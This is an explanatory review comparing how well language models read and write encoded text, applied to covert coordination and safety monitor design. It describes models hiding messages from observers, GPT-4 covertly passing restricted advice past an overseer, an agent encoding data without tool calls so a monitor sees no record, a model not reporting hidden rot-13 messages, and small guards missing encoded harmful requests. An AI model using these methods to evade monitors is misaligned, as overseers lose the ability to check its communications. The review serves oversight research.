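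The writer's difficulty was clearer with longer messages. Qwen3-4B, another small model, made each of the four word choices correctly about 80% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right 41% of the time, close to the 39% the researchers observed. Yet the reader returned the correct four bits in 91% of cases, which again suggests that it had some clue the check did not measure.

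The researchers then varied how many keywords GPT had to place. With two keywords, GPT recovered 91% of the messages, and 73% of attempts both succeeded and followed the rule completely without stating the message. With four, recovery fell only to 81%, but the share that also followed the rule fell to 45%.

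## Do larger models, step-by-step reasoning and tools close the gap?

Running code closes the gap for any encoding whose rule the model knows, because a program can encode and decode text exactly. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning have improved both reading and writing, so scores for both are near 100% on short texts in common encodings. Writing may still be harder than reading, but scores this high can't differ enough to show it.

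### Model size

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, six models released between 2019 and 2023 had to encode a text, such as the word "environment", and then decode it. GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B never succeeded. GPT-3.5 succeeded once in 100 attempts with the Caesar cipher and never with base64. GPT-4 succeeded 92% of the time with base64 and 54% with the Caesar cipher.

The jump looks sudden partly because a single wrong character counts as a failure, which can make steady improvement look like a new ability. In base64, "environment" takes 16 characters. If mistakes were independent, a model that got each character right half the time would almost never write the word correctly. At 90% accuracy per character it would succeed 19% of the time, and at 99% it would succeed 85% of the time.

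Factors other than size also matter. Llama 2 failed every time, even with 70 billion parameters, while Gross and colleagues found that Gemma 2, a later model with 9 billion, wrote 16 of 30 common words correctly in base64. The later model probably benefited from better training.

These round-trip scores are a poor measure of the read-write gap. A model must normally read and write a code at least as accurately as it completes the round trip, so GPT-4's 92% on base64 means that its reading and writing accuracy on those texts differed by at most 8 percentage points. Its 54% on the Caesar cipher allows a gap of up to 46 points, and a score of zero allows any gap at all. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-3.5 deciphered 21% of rot-13 sentences and enciphered 2%. If those successes were independent, it would complete only 0.4% of round trips, a score that is hard to distinguish from that of a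 model with no ability to do either.

Another weakness of the Caesar score is that a model would have passed even if it used the same wrong shift to encode and decode. The sample prompts named the cipher but not the shift, and GPT-4 chose three, the most familiar shift.

#### Does reading come first?

GPT-3.5 could read some rot-13 but write almost none, which suggests that reading develops earlier. *Base64Bench* offers some support for this. Models with about 8 billion parameters could barely read or write base64, and those with about 17 billion began to succeed. The three models that stood out for reading much better than they wrote were all smaller versions of larger models, while the best models had smaller gaps.

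This is the pattern to expect if reading is always somewhat easier. Suppose the odds of reading a text correctly are always four times the odds of writing it correctly, which is close to the ratio for GPT-4 on ordinary rot-13 sentences. The gap would then change as the model improved:

| Writing | Reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points |
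| 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 points |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 points |

The gap between reading and writing encoded text widens and narrows as models improve, although the relative difficulty of the two tasks stays the same. The gap can be small either because a weak model does both tasks badly or because a strong model does both well.

One exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is also a smaller version of a larger model but wrote base64 better than it read it. Companies train these models on different data and don't publish most of their sizes. A cleaner test would score one model's reading and writing of encoded text at regular intervals during training.

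### What written-out steps change

A model that writes out its steps can convert one letter per line. To read "fgnl" in rot-13, it writes that f becomes s, g becomes t, n becomes a and l becomes y, then joins the results into "stay". Each line is an easy lookup, and the model can copy the final answer from the lines above.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, measured how much step-by-step reasoning helps with reading. They tested GPT-4 on seven-letter words enciphered with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it decoded no words correctly for most of the shifts. When the prompt told it to go letter by letter, it decoded 32% of the words on average. Seven independent steps would produce that result if each were correct about 85% of the time.

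GPT-4 scored almost perfectly when the same task used sequences of numbers in place of letters, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. It could do the reasoning needed to decode every word, but did it less reliably with letters.

GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again toward 25, as if it sometimes moved letters one step forward instead of 25 steps back. Accuracy was also unusually high at the familiar shift of 13. GPT-4 did better when the answer was a real word such as "mariner" than when it was nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

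Writing out the steps therefore doesn't remove the effect of output probability, which is the best-supported explanation of the read-write gap. Prabhakar and colleagues tested only reading, but their results suggest that steps would help models decode ordinary words more than encode them, because a correctly enciphered word is an improbable string such as "xcbrouw". This fits the finding in *Embers of Autoregression* that step-by-step prompts helped GPT-4 decode shift ciphers but seemed to make its encoding worse.

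#### Reasoning models

Training rewards reasoning models for steps that lead to right answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* tested an early version of one such model, OpenAI's o1, in September 2024. The model's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

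But o1 had overcome some weaknesses of older models. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of several tasks, including writing in Pig Latin, where a rare version had cut GPT-4's accuracy to a third. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but the results are still useful evidence that better reasoning can raise scores a great deal without removing the bias toward likely text.

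Reasoning could help writing in particular, because a model that reads well can decode the string it has written and compare the result with the original. This didn't always work in early reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, failed five times to encode one nonsense phrase. Checking is easier when reading. In an informal test in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026), a DeepSeek model converted a rot-13 message letter by letter, guessed that one word was "UNDERSTAND", and went back over the letters to confirm it.

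The best comparison of reading and writing with and without reasoning training comes from the compression tests by Maveli and colleagues. They include a matched pair, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and QwQ-32B, of which only QwQ had training focused on reasoning. With run-length encoding, the two scored as follows when they had the program for the task:

| Model | Writing | Reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.4% | 41.6% | 15.2 points |
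| QwQ-32B | 57.6% | 53.2% | −4.4 points |

The scores count a text as correct if at least one of five attempts was right. QwQ scored 31 points higher than Qwen2.5-Coder at writing and 12 points higher at reading, so the gap disappeared even though QwQ's scores were well below the maximum. With 250 texts, QwQ's slightly higher score for writing than for reading could be chance, but Qwen2.5-Coder's 15-point gap in favor of reading is unlikely to be. The two models may differ in ways other than reasoning, but this is the strongest sign that reasoning can help writing more than reading.

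Further training doesn't close the gap for every rule. Maveli and colleagues trained QwQ on fewer than 100 worked examples for each algorithm. With Huffman coding, its reading score rose from 7.9% to 35%, while its writing score stayed at zero. With arithmetic coding, its writing score rose from 27.6% to 78.6% and its reading score from 2.3% to 30.8%. The scores after training seem to come from a smaller set of texts, so the exact gains are uncertain, but in both cases the model still did much worse in the harder direction. When the researchers instead had models critique and revise their own answers, most of the gain came in the first round.

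### When the model has to infer the rule

In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave models a harder reading task. They enciphered 262 texts in nine ways, for 2,358 problems in total. Many of the texts contained invented private data such as passport numbers. In each problem, the model saw three texts with their enciphered forms and had to work out the rule and decipher a fourth. An answer counted only if every character was right.

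| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 83% | 60% | 73% | 32% | 38% |
| Atbash (alphabet reversed) | 75% | 79% | 59% | 15% | 3% |
| Polybius (letters as grid positions) | 73% | 79% | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Vigenère (shift changes with a keyword) | 2% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Text reversed | 64% | 15% | 11% | 28% | 25% |
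| Neighboring characters swapped | 7% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| DualAvgCode (custom) | 5% | 50% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| ParityShift (custom) | 58% | 12% | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| WordShift (custom) | 39% | 30% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| All nine | 45% | 41% | 26% | 10% | 9% |

The reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did much better than most ordinary chat models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, had the highest average. Reasoning even seemed to hurt on the simplest task, restoring reversed text. DeepSeek-R1 restored 11% of the texts, while DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, restored 28%. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overanalyze easy problems.

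Identifying the cipher was a large part of the difficulty for some models. When the prompt also named the cipher, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose by 32 points, and o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, gained 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 5, so most of its remaining mistakes were in finding the key or applying the cipher.

Predictable text was easier for models to decode here too. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable plaintexts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%. Models also replaced words with synonyms, which shows that they had deciphered part of a text and guessed the rest.

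*CipherBank* can't show a gap between reading and writing because it has no enciphering tasks. A low score also doesn't mean that a model writes encoded text badly, because a model that can't infer a rule from three examples might still apply it perfectly once someone explains it.

### Running code

When a model can run code, output probability no longer affects the conversion, because a program treats "mariner" and "xcbrouw" alike. Length doesn't matter much either. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* suggests that developers add components that run Python and make no judgments about probability.

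In Musawi and Lu's tests, GPT-4o wrote correct programs for the Caesar cipher but couldn't reliably apply the cipher itself. Running the code provides the reliable execution that the model lacked.

Tools made the clearest difference with AES encryption. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, GPT-4 never managed to encrypt or decrypt anything with AES on its own, even with the key. In one example, it listed the right general steps but wrote that it couldn't carry them out. With a code interpreter, it generated a key and encrypted text using standard Python libraries.

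The model may still have to copy text into the program and copy the result into its answer. Reading and writing each require copying the plaintext once and the encoded string once, so copying should add little to the gap. An agent can avoid this copying by having the program read from one file and write to another.

Tools help less if the model doesn't recognize the need for one. In Graves's tests with invisible characters, models with Python rarely followed hidden messages unless the prompt hinted at them. This problem can affect reading but not writing, because a model writing encoded text has already identified the encoding.

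#### Secret rules

A model also can't use code to apply a rule it doesn't have. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* includes a task in which a model must decode a word with "the scramble1 cipher", a made-up substitution. The model can't work out from the name which letter replaces which, so it needs either the list of replacements or a tool that contains it.

When the rule or key is secret, encoded text becomes harder to read than to write. Anyone with the key can encode a message with a short program, while a reader without it has to break the cipher. Counting letter frequencies can break a simple substitution cipher if there is enough text, although GPT-5.1 failed to solve one in an unknown language in *Rashid*. Modern encryption aims to make reading without the key impossible in practice.

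*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents can break cryptographic schemes. In its easier tier, success rates ranged from 65.3% for GLM-5.2, an open model, to 85.7% for Claude Mythos 5, with two attempts at each task. In the harder tier, Mythos 5 broke 35.7% of the most simplified versions but only 8.9% of the full ones. The agents had to discover an attack, which is much harder than decoding a known format, so the results don't measure the gap between reading and writing base64 or rot-13. They do show that a model that reads known encodings well can still fail to read a secret one.

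### Models from 2026

Current models have overcome many of the old reading failures. The three inexpensive models tested by Tailor and colleagues read nearly all literal base64 and hexadecimal strings. That test included no literal binary, but a November 2026 study included it and also tested writing.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, gave six models small computer programs in the form a processor runs, written out as 0s and 1s. The programs averaged 1,526 bytes, or about 12,200 binary digits. The model received a short request for a change, such as returning 84 instead of 56, and had to answer with the exact bits to replace. It had no tools and one attempt, and hidden tests ran the edited program.

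Half of the prompts also included the output of a disassembler, a program that translates machine code into readable instructions. This did most of the reading for the model but left it to write the new bits. Each model had 500 runs in each condition:

| Model | Solved with bits only | Solved with bits and disassembler output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 491 | 498 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 238 | 490 |
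| gpt-oss-120b | 89 | 190 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 112 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 47 | 142 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 25 | 90 |

Claude Opus 5.5 could do both parts. When given only the bits, it used an average of 1,363 output tokens, too few to write out every byte of the program, so it must have done much of the reading without written steps. It did about as well when Chacón Sartori replaced the bits with hexadecimal, solving 194 of 200 runs compared with 191 for the bits.

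DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had more trouble reading than writing. When the disassembler translated the program first, the model produced correct edits 98% of the time. Without the disassembler, it hit the limit of 60,000 output tokens in about half of its runs, but solved the task in almost every run it finished. It could read the bits, but used about six times as many tokens to do so.

The other four models also failed at writing. Even with the disassembler's output, most of their failures were answers that exceeded the token limit or edits that didn't match the file. In 228 cases, their edits listed an instruction's bytes in the order the disassembler prints them, which is the reverse of the order in the file.

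These results show that difficulty with binary digits is no longer a general limit on language models, and that reading can be the harder part for a capable model. They don't measure a read-write gap in the usual sense, because the models had to read a whole program, while the standard solution changes at most 49 bytes. The disassembler also displayed the program in a different form, which may have helped by itself.

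Scores for the strongest models are hard to find, partly because safeguards interfere with the tests. *Base64Bench* had to leave out three Claude models, and *CryptanalysisBench* couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5. When Sweigart sent a harmless rot-13 message to several chatbots in April 2026, OpenAI's Instant 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the DeepSeek model read it, but Claude Opus 4.6's safety filter paused the chat. Chacón Sartori's study didn't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. Published results may therefore understate how well the best models can read and write encoded text.

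### A ceiling or a real change?

If a gap has closed only because both scores are near 100%, it should reopen on harder material, and longer text alone can be enough. Suppose a model gets each output character right 99.9% of the time, independently, whether it is reading or writing base64. It would still make more mistakes when writing, because base64 is about a third longer than the text it encodes. With texts of 20 characters, it would read 98% correctly and write 97% correctly. With texts of 1,500 characters, it would read 22% and write 14%.

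*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* tested o1 on harder material to check whether its performance had stopped depending on how common a task was. The model decoded a shift of 12 about as well as the far more common shift of 13 when the sentences were likely, but did better with 13 when they were less likely. It had also seemed equally good at sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but alphabetical order was clearly easier when every word began with "i".

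The number of reasoning tokens a model uses can show that one task is harder than another even when its accuracy on both is about the same. o1 formed acronyms from the first letter of each word with 100% accuracy and from the second letter with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second-letter version, which is the rarer task. Researchers could compare reading and writing encoded text in the same way. If a model reads and writes base64 equally well but needs many more tokens to write it, writing is still harder for that model.

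QwQ's result on run-length encoding is better evidence of a real change, because its scores of 57.6% and 53.2% left plenty of room for a gap. A code tool also removes the cause of the gap, but only while the model can use it instead of relying on its own writing.

A model with a high average can also make the same mistake consistently. Eight of Claude Opus 5.5's nine failures with bits alone came from one kind of task, in which it kept an instruction that compares numbers as if they could be negative. The correct instruction differed by one bit. Chacón Sartori reran, five times each, the ten prompts of this kind that gave the model no source code. Counting the original runs, the model failed 43 of 60 times and kept the wrong comparison in all 43.

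## What does the gap mean for covert coordination between models?

The gap helps an observer who knows the encoding rule, because the observer only has to read the hidden message, while the models exchanging it also have to write it correctly, which is usually harder. The observer loses this advantage if it is a weaker model, lacks a secret or a tool that the others have, or doesn't know a private rule that the others learned in training.

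### What a hidden exchange needs

Two models can exchange a hidden message only if they share a rule for encoding it, the sender can write it, the receiver can read it, and the observer can't.

Most tests give the models a shared rule, so it is easy to overlook that they need one. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules a system's designer intended, and secret collusion as collusion through messages that look innocent. According to the paper, a sender and receiver who aren't given a shared rule have to settle on a set of possible messages and how to encode and decode them, without discussing it in front of the observer. They can do this if both already know the same facts from their prompts or their training. Otherwise, each has to guess what the other will choose by looking for a Schelling point, an obvious choice such as the main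 station for two people who lose each other in a city.

Two copies of GPT-4, working separately, chose the same simple encoding scheme about 56% of the time and the same complex scheme about 16% of the time. An observer running the same model can also guess any rule that the copies can guess. The sender could announce the rule instead, but then the observer could read the announcement.

### How often a message gets through

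Once the models share a rule, a simple estimate of their success is:

Success = writing accuracy × reading accuracy

At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's *Base64Bench* scores for random strings of about 130 characters, a key of that length sent from one copy to another would arrive intact about a quarter of the time:

0.42 × 0.58 ≈ 0.24

This assumes that strings that are hard for the sender are no harder than average for the receiver. If the same strings are easy for both, the success rate could be as high as 42%. If the receiver has to reply with a key of its own, the whole exchange succeeds only about 6% of the time.

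Short messages do much better. Suppose both models get each character right 99.5% of the time, independently. A 20-character message takes 28 characters in base64, so:

Writing: 0.995^28 ≈ 0.87

Reading: 0.995^20 ≈ 0.90

Success: 0.87 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

With rot-13, which keeps the length the same, the success rate would be 82%. At the same accuracy per character, the 130-character key would get through in base64 22% of the time, close to the 24% above. So the key does worse mainly because it is longer.

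These figures count only perfect copies, so they understate how well sentences get through. A reader who receives "meet at the nroth gate" can correct it, because spelling and grammar rule out most alternatives. A random key has no such pattern, so nothing in it shows which character is wrong, and a system that checks the key will reject it. Even in a sentence, though, the receiver has no reason to suspect a mistake if "meet at 7" becomes "meet at 9".

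### Why the gap favors the observer

If a receiver can read a message, an equally able observer who knows the rule can probably read it too. If the sender garbles the message, neither of them gets it. For a message to arrive unseen, the observer has to fail where the receiver succeeds:

Unseen success = writing accuracy × receiver's reading accuracy × (1 − observer's reading accuracy)

For the 130-character key, with an observer that reads as well as the receiver, this gives 0.42 × 0.58 × 0.42, or about 10%.

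Better models make covert coordination harder. Suppose the sender writes perfectly, and the receiver and observer read equally well but make independent mistakes. The share of messages that only the receiver reads correctly peaks at 25%, when each reads half of them correctly. It falls to about 1% when each reads 99% correctly. If the observer is a copy of the receiver, the two will probably fail on the same strings, so even fewer messages will get past the observer.

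If models could write encodings that they couldn't read, a sender could get a message past an observer of equal ability, and a person with a computer could decode it later. But most models tested on base64 were better at reading it than writing it, with a few exceptions such as Claude Sonnet 4.

### Measuring what an observer misses

Anwar and colleagues define steganography by what different readers can do with a text. Older definitions depend on whether the text differs statistically from ordinary text, so applying them requires a reliable sample of ordinary text. No such sample exists for a model's written reasoning, because models differ in how they normally reason and nobody can be sure which examples are free of hidden messages.

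They compare a receiver, which knows the rule, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both do the same task with and without the text:

Usable information = score with the text − score without it

Steganographic gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

A text is steganographic if the gap is positive. The gap divided by the receiver's usable information is the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel misses. If a text raises the receiver's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, the gap is 40 points and the sentinel misses 80% of the benefit.

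Under this definition, the text doesn't have to look innocent. Base64 can be steganographic, but only if the sentinel can't read it. A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide something, because the sentinel may just be a weaker reader. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels, since a gap that remains with very capable ones is stronger evidence.

The result also depends on the task. In one experiment, a model learned to summarize loan applications from data in which the bank always rejected English applicants and always accepted Welsh ones. It also learned to hint at the decision through the tone of its summaries. A model without this training could predict the decision from the summaries just as accurately, at about 88%, so the tone was a public signal and the gap was not positive. But neither model could work out the applicant's nationality from the summaries,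 even though nationality had determined the tone. A model can therefore learn to write a signal without being able to identify its cause from the text.

### Where the argument fails

#### A weaker observer

Even a public cipher can hide a message from a weak reader. Anwar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, another copy's reasoning with a growing share of the words in rot-13. The intended receiver saw the original text, to simulate a perfect reader. When every word was in rot-13, the model reading the encoded text got no benefit from the reasoning. It had to answer immediately, so it might have done better with time to decode.

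An observer may also be able to read a message but not read it. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four models simple checking tasks on a simulated message board. Some pages contained a message addressed to another AI, either in plain English or in rot-13. The models also had to provide a six-letter reference code that appeared only inside the message, which gave them a reason to look at it.

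The models recovered the code in 511 of 512 plain-text sessions but only 135 of 512 rot-13 sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered at least 118 of those 135 codes in its 128 rot-13 sessions, while the other three models together recovered at most 17 in 384 sessions. Some of their failures weren't reading failures, because filters stopped 87 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's sessions and Qwen3.5 often gave the code in its enciphered form, which the instructions didn't rule out.

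GPT-5.6 Sol told users about rot-13 messages only when they had asked to hear about messages for other AI agents. In the 64 sessions where the user hadn't asked, Sol recovered the code at least 54 times but never said that the page contained a message for another AI. In the 64 sessions where the user had asked, it always reported the message. Recovering the code doesn't prove that Sol understood the rest of the message, but it also didn't mention plain-text messages unless asked.

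#### A shared secret

An observer may know the method but not the key. In a test described in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, GPT-4 had confidential information about companies and instructions not to share it. It was also told that an overseer was checking its answers, and it refused to give a user advice based on the information. But when its prompt included knowledge that the user shared and the overseer seemed to lack, GPT-4 used that knowledge as a code to give the advice.

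People supplied the secret in that test. Copies of a model don't automatically have one, because an observer running the same model has access to everything they learned. A shared secret key makes it possible in principle to hide a message in text that no statistical test can distinguish from ordinary text.

#### Tools

A program that does the conversion helps whoever has it. In the 130-character key example, when all three models worked without tools, about 10% of keys reached the receiver without the observer being able to read them. That rises to 18% if the receiver is a person or a model with a program, because the receiver no longer makes mistakes. If the sender has a program too, it rises to 42%, the share that the unaided observer can't read. Giving the observer the same program reduces it to zero, unless the sender and receiver use encryption and keep the encryption key secret.

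However, using a tool to encode text can leave evidence. *Base64Bench* describes an agent that encodes private data without running code, so that a monitor has no tool call to inspect. Writing accuracy therefore matters most when a sender works without tools to avoid leaving such a record.

#### Training on a private rule

Training can give models a rule that appears in no prompt. Anwar and colleagues trained small models to track a coin through a series of flips while using code words in their reasoning. One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another had a larger code, in which "East" could also mean heads and "West" could also mean tails. The table shows how much the second model's reasoning helped three readers:

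| Reader | Gain in accuracy | Share of the benefit missed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 52 points | About 0% |
| The model that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" | 37 points | 29% |
| A model trained without code words | About 4 points | 92% |

The code wasn't hard to break. When the researchers made sentinels reason for longer about text that used "Sun" and "Moon", the sentinels worked out the meanings more often and the gap shrank.

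In a more demanding test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning written in a substitution cipher. The reasoning described a secret input, which a reader then had to try to recover. The trained GPT-4.1's advantage over the sentinels grew with more training. Sentinels based on the original GPT-4.1 had a smaller disadvantage than those based on GPT-5, the newer model. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may encode text in similar ways, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have interfered.

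#### A pattern nobody explained

The argument also depends on the observer knowing how the message appears in the text. Tailor and colleagues found that Claude and GPT missed almost all the messages Gemini hid in patterns of its own, and an observer of similar ability could miss such messages too.

A model receiving an encoded message has the same problem as an outside observer if neither has been told how the encoding works. Unexplained patterns are therefore most useful between copies of one model, and the observer most likely to read them is another copy of that model.

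### When secrecy pays

Models that can exchange hidden messages still need a reason to do so. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* shows how a badly designed goal could supply one, even if the models have no wish to deceive. The paper divides an agent's score into a main goal, such as profit, and conditions on how to reach it, such as not committing fraud. If colluding raises profit and only agents that get caught lose points, an agent scores best by colluding secretly.

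Suppose honest trading scores 10, colluding adds 5, and getting caught subtracts 8. Secret collusion then scores 15, honest trading 10 and open collusion 7. The paper's ranking always puts honest trading above open collusion, but this holds only if the penalty is larger than the gain. With a penalty of 3, open collusion would score 12.

The calculation also assumes that the secret messages work and that nobody else can read them. If the agents have to exchange the 130-character key, and the observer reads as well as the receiver, the receiver gets the key 24% of the time and the observer also gets it 24% of the time. The expected score is then:

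10 + 0.24 × 5 − 0.24 × 8 ≈ 9.3

This is worse than honest trading. An equally able observer therefore removes the incentive as long as the penalty is larger than the gain.

### What models have done in public

#### Base64 on Reddit

The clearest public case comes from Reddit in 2025. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds of accounts that posted long mystical texts by chatbot characters, mostly from ChatGPT. Some characters talked to each other through users who copied the messages back and forth. In one conversation, they exchanged code-like text containing a base64 encoding function and then wrote only in base64. Lopez concludes that they encoded the text without running code, because the base64 was corrupted in places and the spelling got much worse.

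A comment under *Base64Bench* quotes a corrupted message that probably comes from the same conversation. It begins `4p+Q1RFTklEQURF`, which should almost certainly be `4p+QQ1RFTklEQURF`, with two Qs. The missing letter shifts the groups of four, so an ordinary decoder produces a symbol and then nonsense. Regrouping the characters from the Q onward gives "CTENIDADE V: SUPREME SOVEREIGNTY OVERLAP". The writer's single mistake would have ruined a key, but a patient reader can still recover the sentence.

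Lopez decoded the base64 messages and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence. The users who were passing the messages on may not have known what they said. The chatbots seem to have chosen base64, but the record doesn't show what the users had asked for. Many users had started with prompts meant to bring out such a character, and the users chose what to post.

Other messages consisted of emoji and alchemical symbols. Lopez gave one to several models, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. Some found a similar theme, roughly that the mind should not be confined, but the details differed widely. Kimi K2 read it as practical advice about keeping human imagination safe, and Claude Sonnet 4 said it had no meaning. The symbols conveyed a mood or topic, but a receiver could not have recovered exact instructions from them.

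#### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, caused a much bigger scare on weaker evidence. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes agents proposing an "agent-only language for private communication" after one complained that people were taking screenshots. But *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a researcher traced two of the three most viral screenshots about private communication to people marketing AI messaging apps, and that the third showed a post that didn't exist.

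According to The Blaze, one agent, named Lemonade, objected to the idea, replying that "a human with the same tools can decode" any encoding an agent can. This is the argument for the observer's advantage, and it depends on the observer having the same tools.

Posts from agents acting alone are hard to identify. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts, because agents on the site normally became active on a fixed schedule. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person was probably involved. Posts mentioning secret languages made up 0.75% of the total before a 44-hour shutdown and 0.48% after it. Other viral topics fell more sharply, so Li classed the secret-language posts as a mixture of human and autonomous activity.

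These labels are rough, since an agent can post irregularly without a person's help. Li also gives conflicting explanations of the shutdown, saying in one that accounts run by people returned first and in another that scheduled agents did. The percentages count posts about secret languages, not posts written in one. Vexlint's *Moltbook*, a page on a company's website, says that some agents used rot-13 to hide from people, but no traceable post confirms this.

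Agents on Moltbook could also use ordinary software for private messages. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks accounts by how often they linked others in the network. The second-ranked account was an agent promoting ClaudeConnect, a tool for private messages between agents. With such a tool, models don't need to be good at writing encoded text to communicate privately.

#### Prompted and unprompted

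People often supply the goal while the model chooses the method. In the Gemini transcript that led to *Base64Bench*, for example, the user asked for a fictional agent that sets up covert channels to other AI systems. Gemini itself came up with the idea of encoding data in base64 and splitting it into pieces that looked like log identifiers.

The best-documented case of models developing a private language without being asked to happened during training. In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech rewarded chatbots for negotiating well over objects such as books and hats, but not for using normal English. The chatbots drifted into a shorthand in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant "I'll have three, and you have everything else." The shorthand wasn't an attempt to hide anything, and the researchers changed the setup because they wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people.

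Kahn argues that Moltbook's agents, unlike the Facebook chatbots, were finished models that didn't learn from what happened on the site. When they asked for private channels, they were probably imitating science fiction and ordinary online conversation. Agents that kept learning from rewards while working together could develop private codes, much as the Facebook chatbots did, and an observer that hadn't trained with them would not have learned those codes.

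## What does the gap mean for the design of monitors?

A monitor should be able to read every encoding that the model it watches can write. The read-write gap helps the monitor when the two models are equally capable. In practice, though, the monitor is often much smaller, and the difference in ability between the two models can then matter more than the read-write gap within either one. That difference varies by encoding, so a single overall score can't show whether a monitor is good enough.

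### Comparing reading with writing

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two guards, which are small models that label each message safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard has 7 billion. Each guard received the same 100 harmful requests in 19 encodings. The table lists the number each guard blocked next to writing scores from other studies, all without tools.

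| Encoding | What a model could write | Llama Guard 3 blocked | WildGuard blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 42% of random 130-character strings (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0 | 0 |
| Rot-13 | 21% of ordinary sentences (GPT-4) | 2 | 0 |
| Caesar, shift of 3 | 64% of short English phrases (GPT-4o) | 0 | 0 |
| Binary | 98% of edits to binary programs (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Unicode Tags | No published score | 0 | 0 |
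| Invisible characters between visible letters | No published score | 83 | 71 |

The writing scores and the blocking scores come from different texts, and most of the writing scores come from old models. Current models write better, which makes the comparison worse for the guards. The guards blocked 98 and 99 of the 100 requests when the requests were written in plain English.

Given the base64 scores in the table, a model could get 42% of such strings past either guard to a recipient with a decoding program. A newer model that wrote every string correctly would raise this to 100%, even with the same guard. Developers therefore have to repeat the comparison whenever they upgrade or fine-tune the watched model. They should also count a message as successfully written if the recipient could repair its errors, because instructions can still be dangerous with a few wrong letters.

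A monitor that checks prompts has to read any encoded text the watched model can read. The model's weakness at writing such text doesn't help here, because a person can encode a prompt with a program, without mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this harder case, since their guards were given only prompts.

A model's weakness at writing encoded text helps defenders if a second monitor reads the answers. If the model answers a base64 question in plain English, the second monitor can easily read the answer. To get past both monitors, the model has to encode its answer too. Zhang and colleagues cite a test of complete systems by Xin and colleagues (2026), in which nearly every attack triggered at least one filter, on the prompt or the answer.

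### Why a small monitor can fail

Operators want a monitor to be cheap to run because it has to read everything. In *Base64Bench*, models with about 8 billion parameters could barely read base64. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta built Llama Guard 3 on.

The guards only give verdicts, so Zhang and colleagues tested decoding on the underlying models instead. Llama 3.1 8B recovered no plaintext in 12 of the 19 encodings, and Mistral 7B, the model behind WildGuard, recovered none in 14. It seems unlikely that the guards then learned to decode these encodings during safety training.

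A guard's task is even harder because it gives its verdict almost immediately. It has to do any decoding inside the network, while the model it protects may be able to work through the string letter by letter.

Filters also have a theoretical limit. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Fairoze and colleagues (2026) that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in every case. Fairoze and colleagues also constructed prompts that defeated four commercial systems and 14 open guards. This limit doesn't apply to base64, which a simple program can decode in a fraction of a second. Small guards fail on base64 because they lack the skill, not because decoding it needs more computing power.

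### Unread, or read and not acted on

An encoded request can get past a guard either because the guard never recovered the harmful content or because it recovered the content and still answered "safe". In the first case, training the guard to give better verdicts won't help, because it has no decoded content to judge. It needs a decoder, or a more capable model has to replace it. In the second case, more safety training may be enough.

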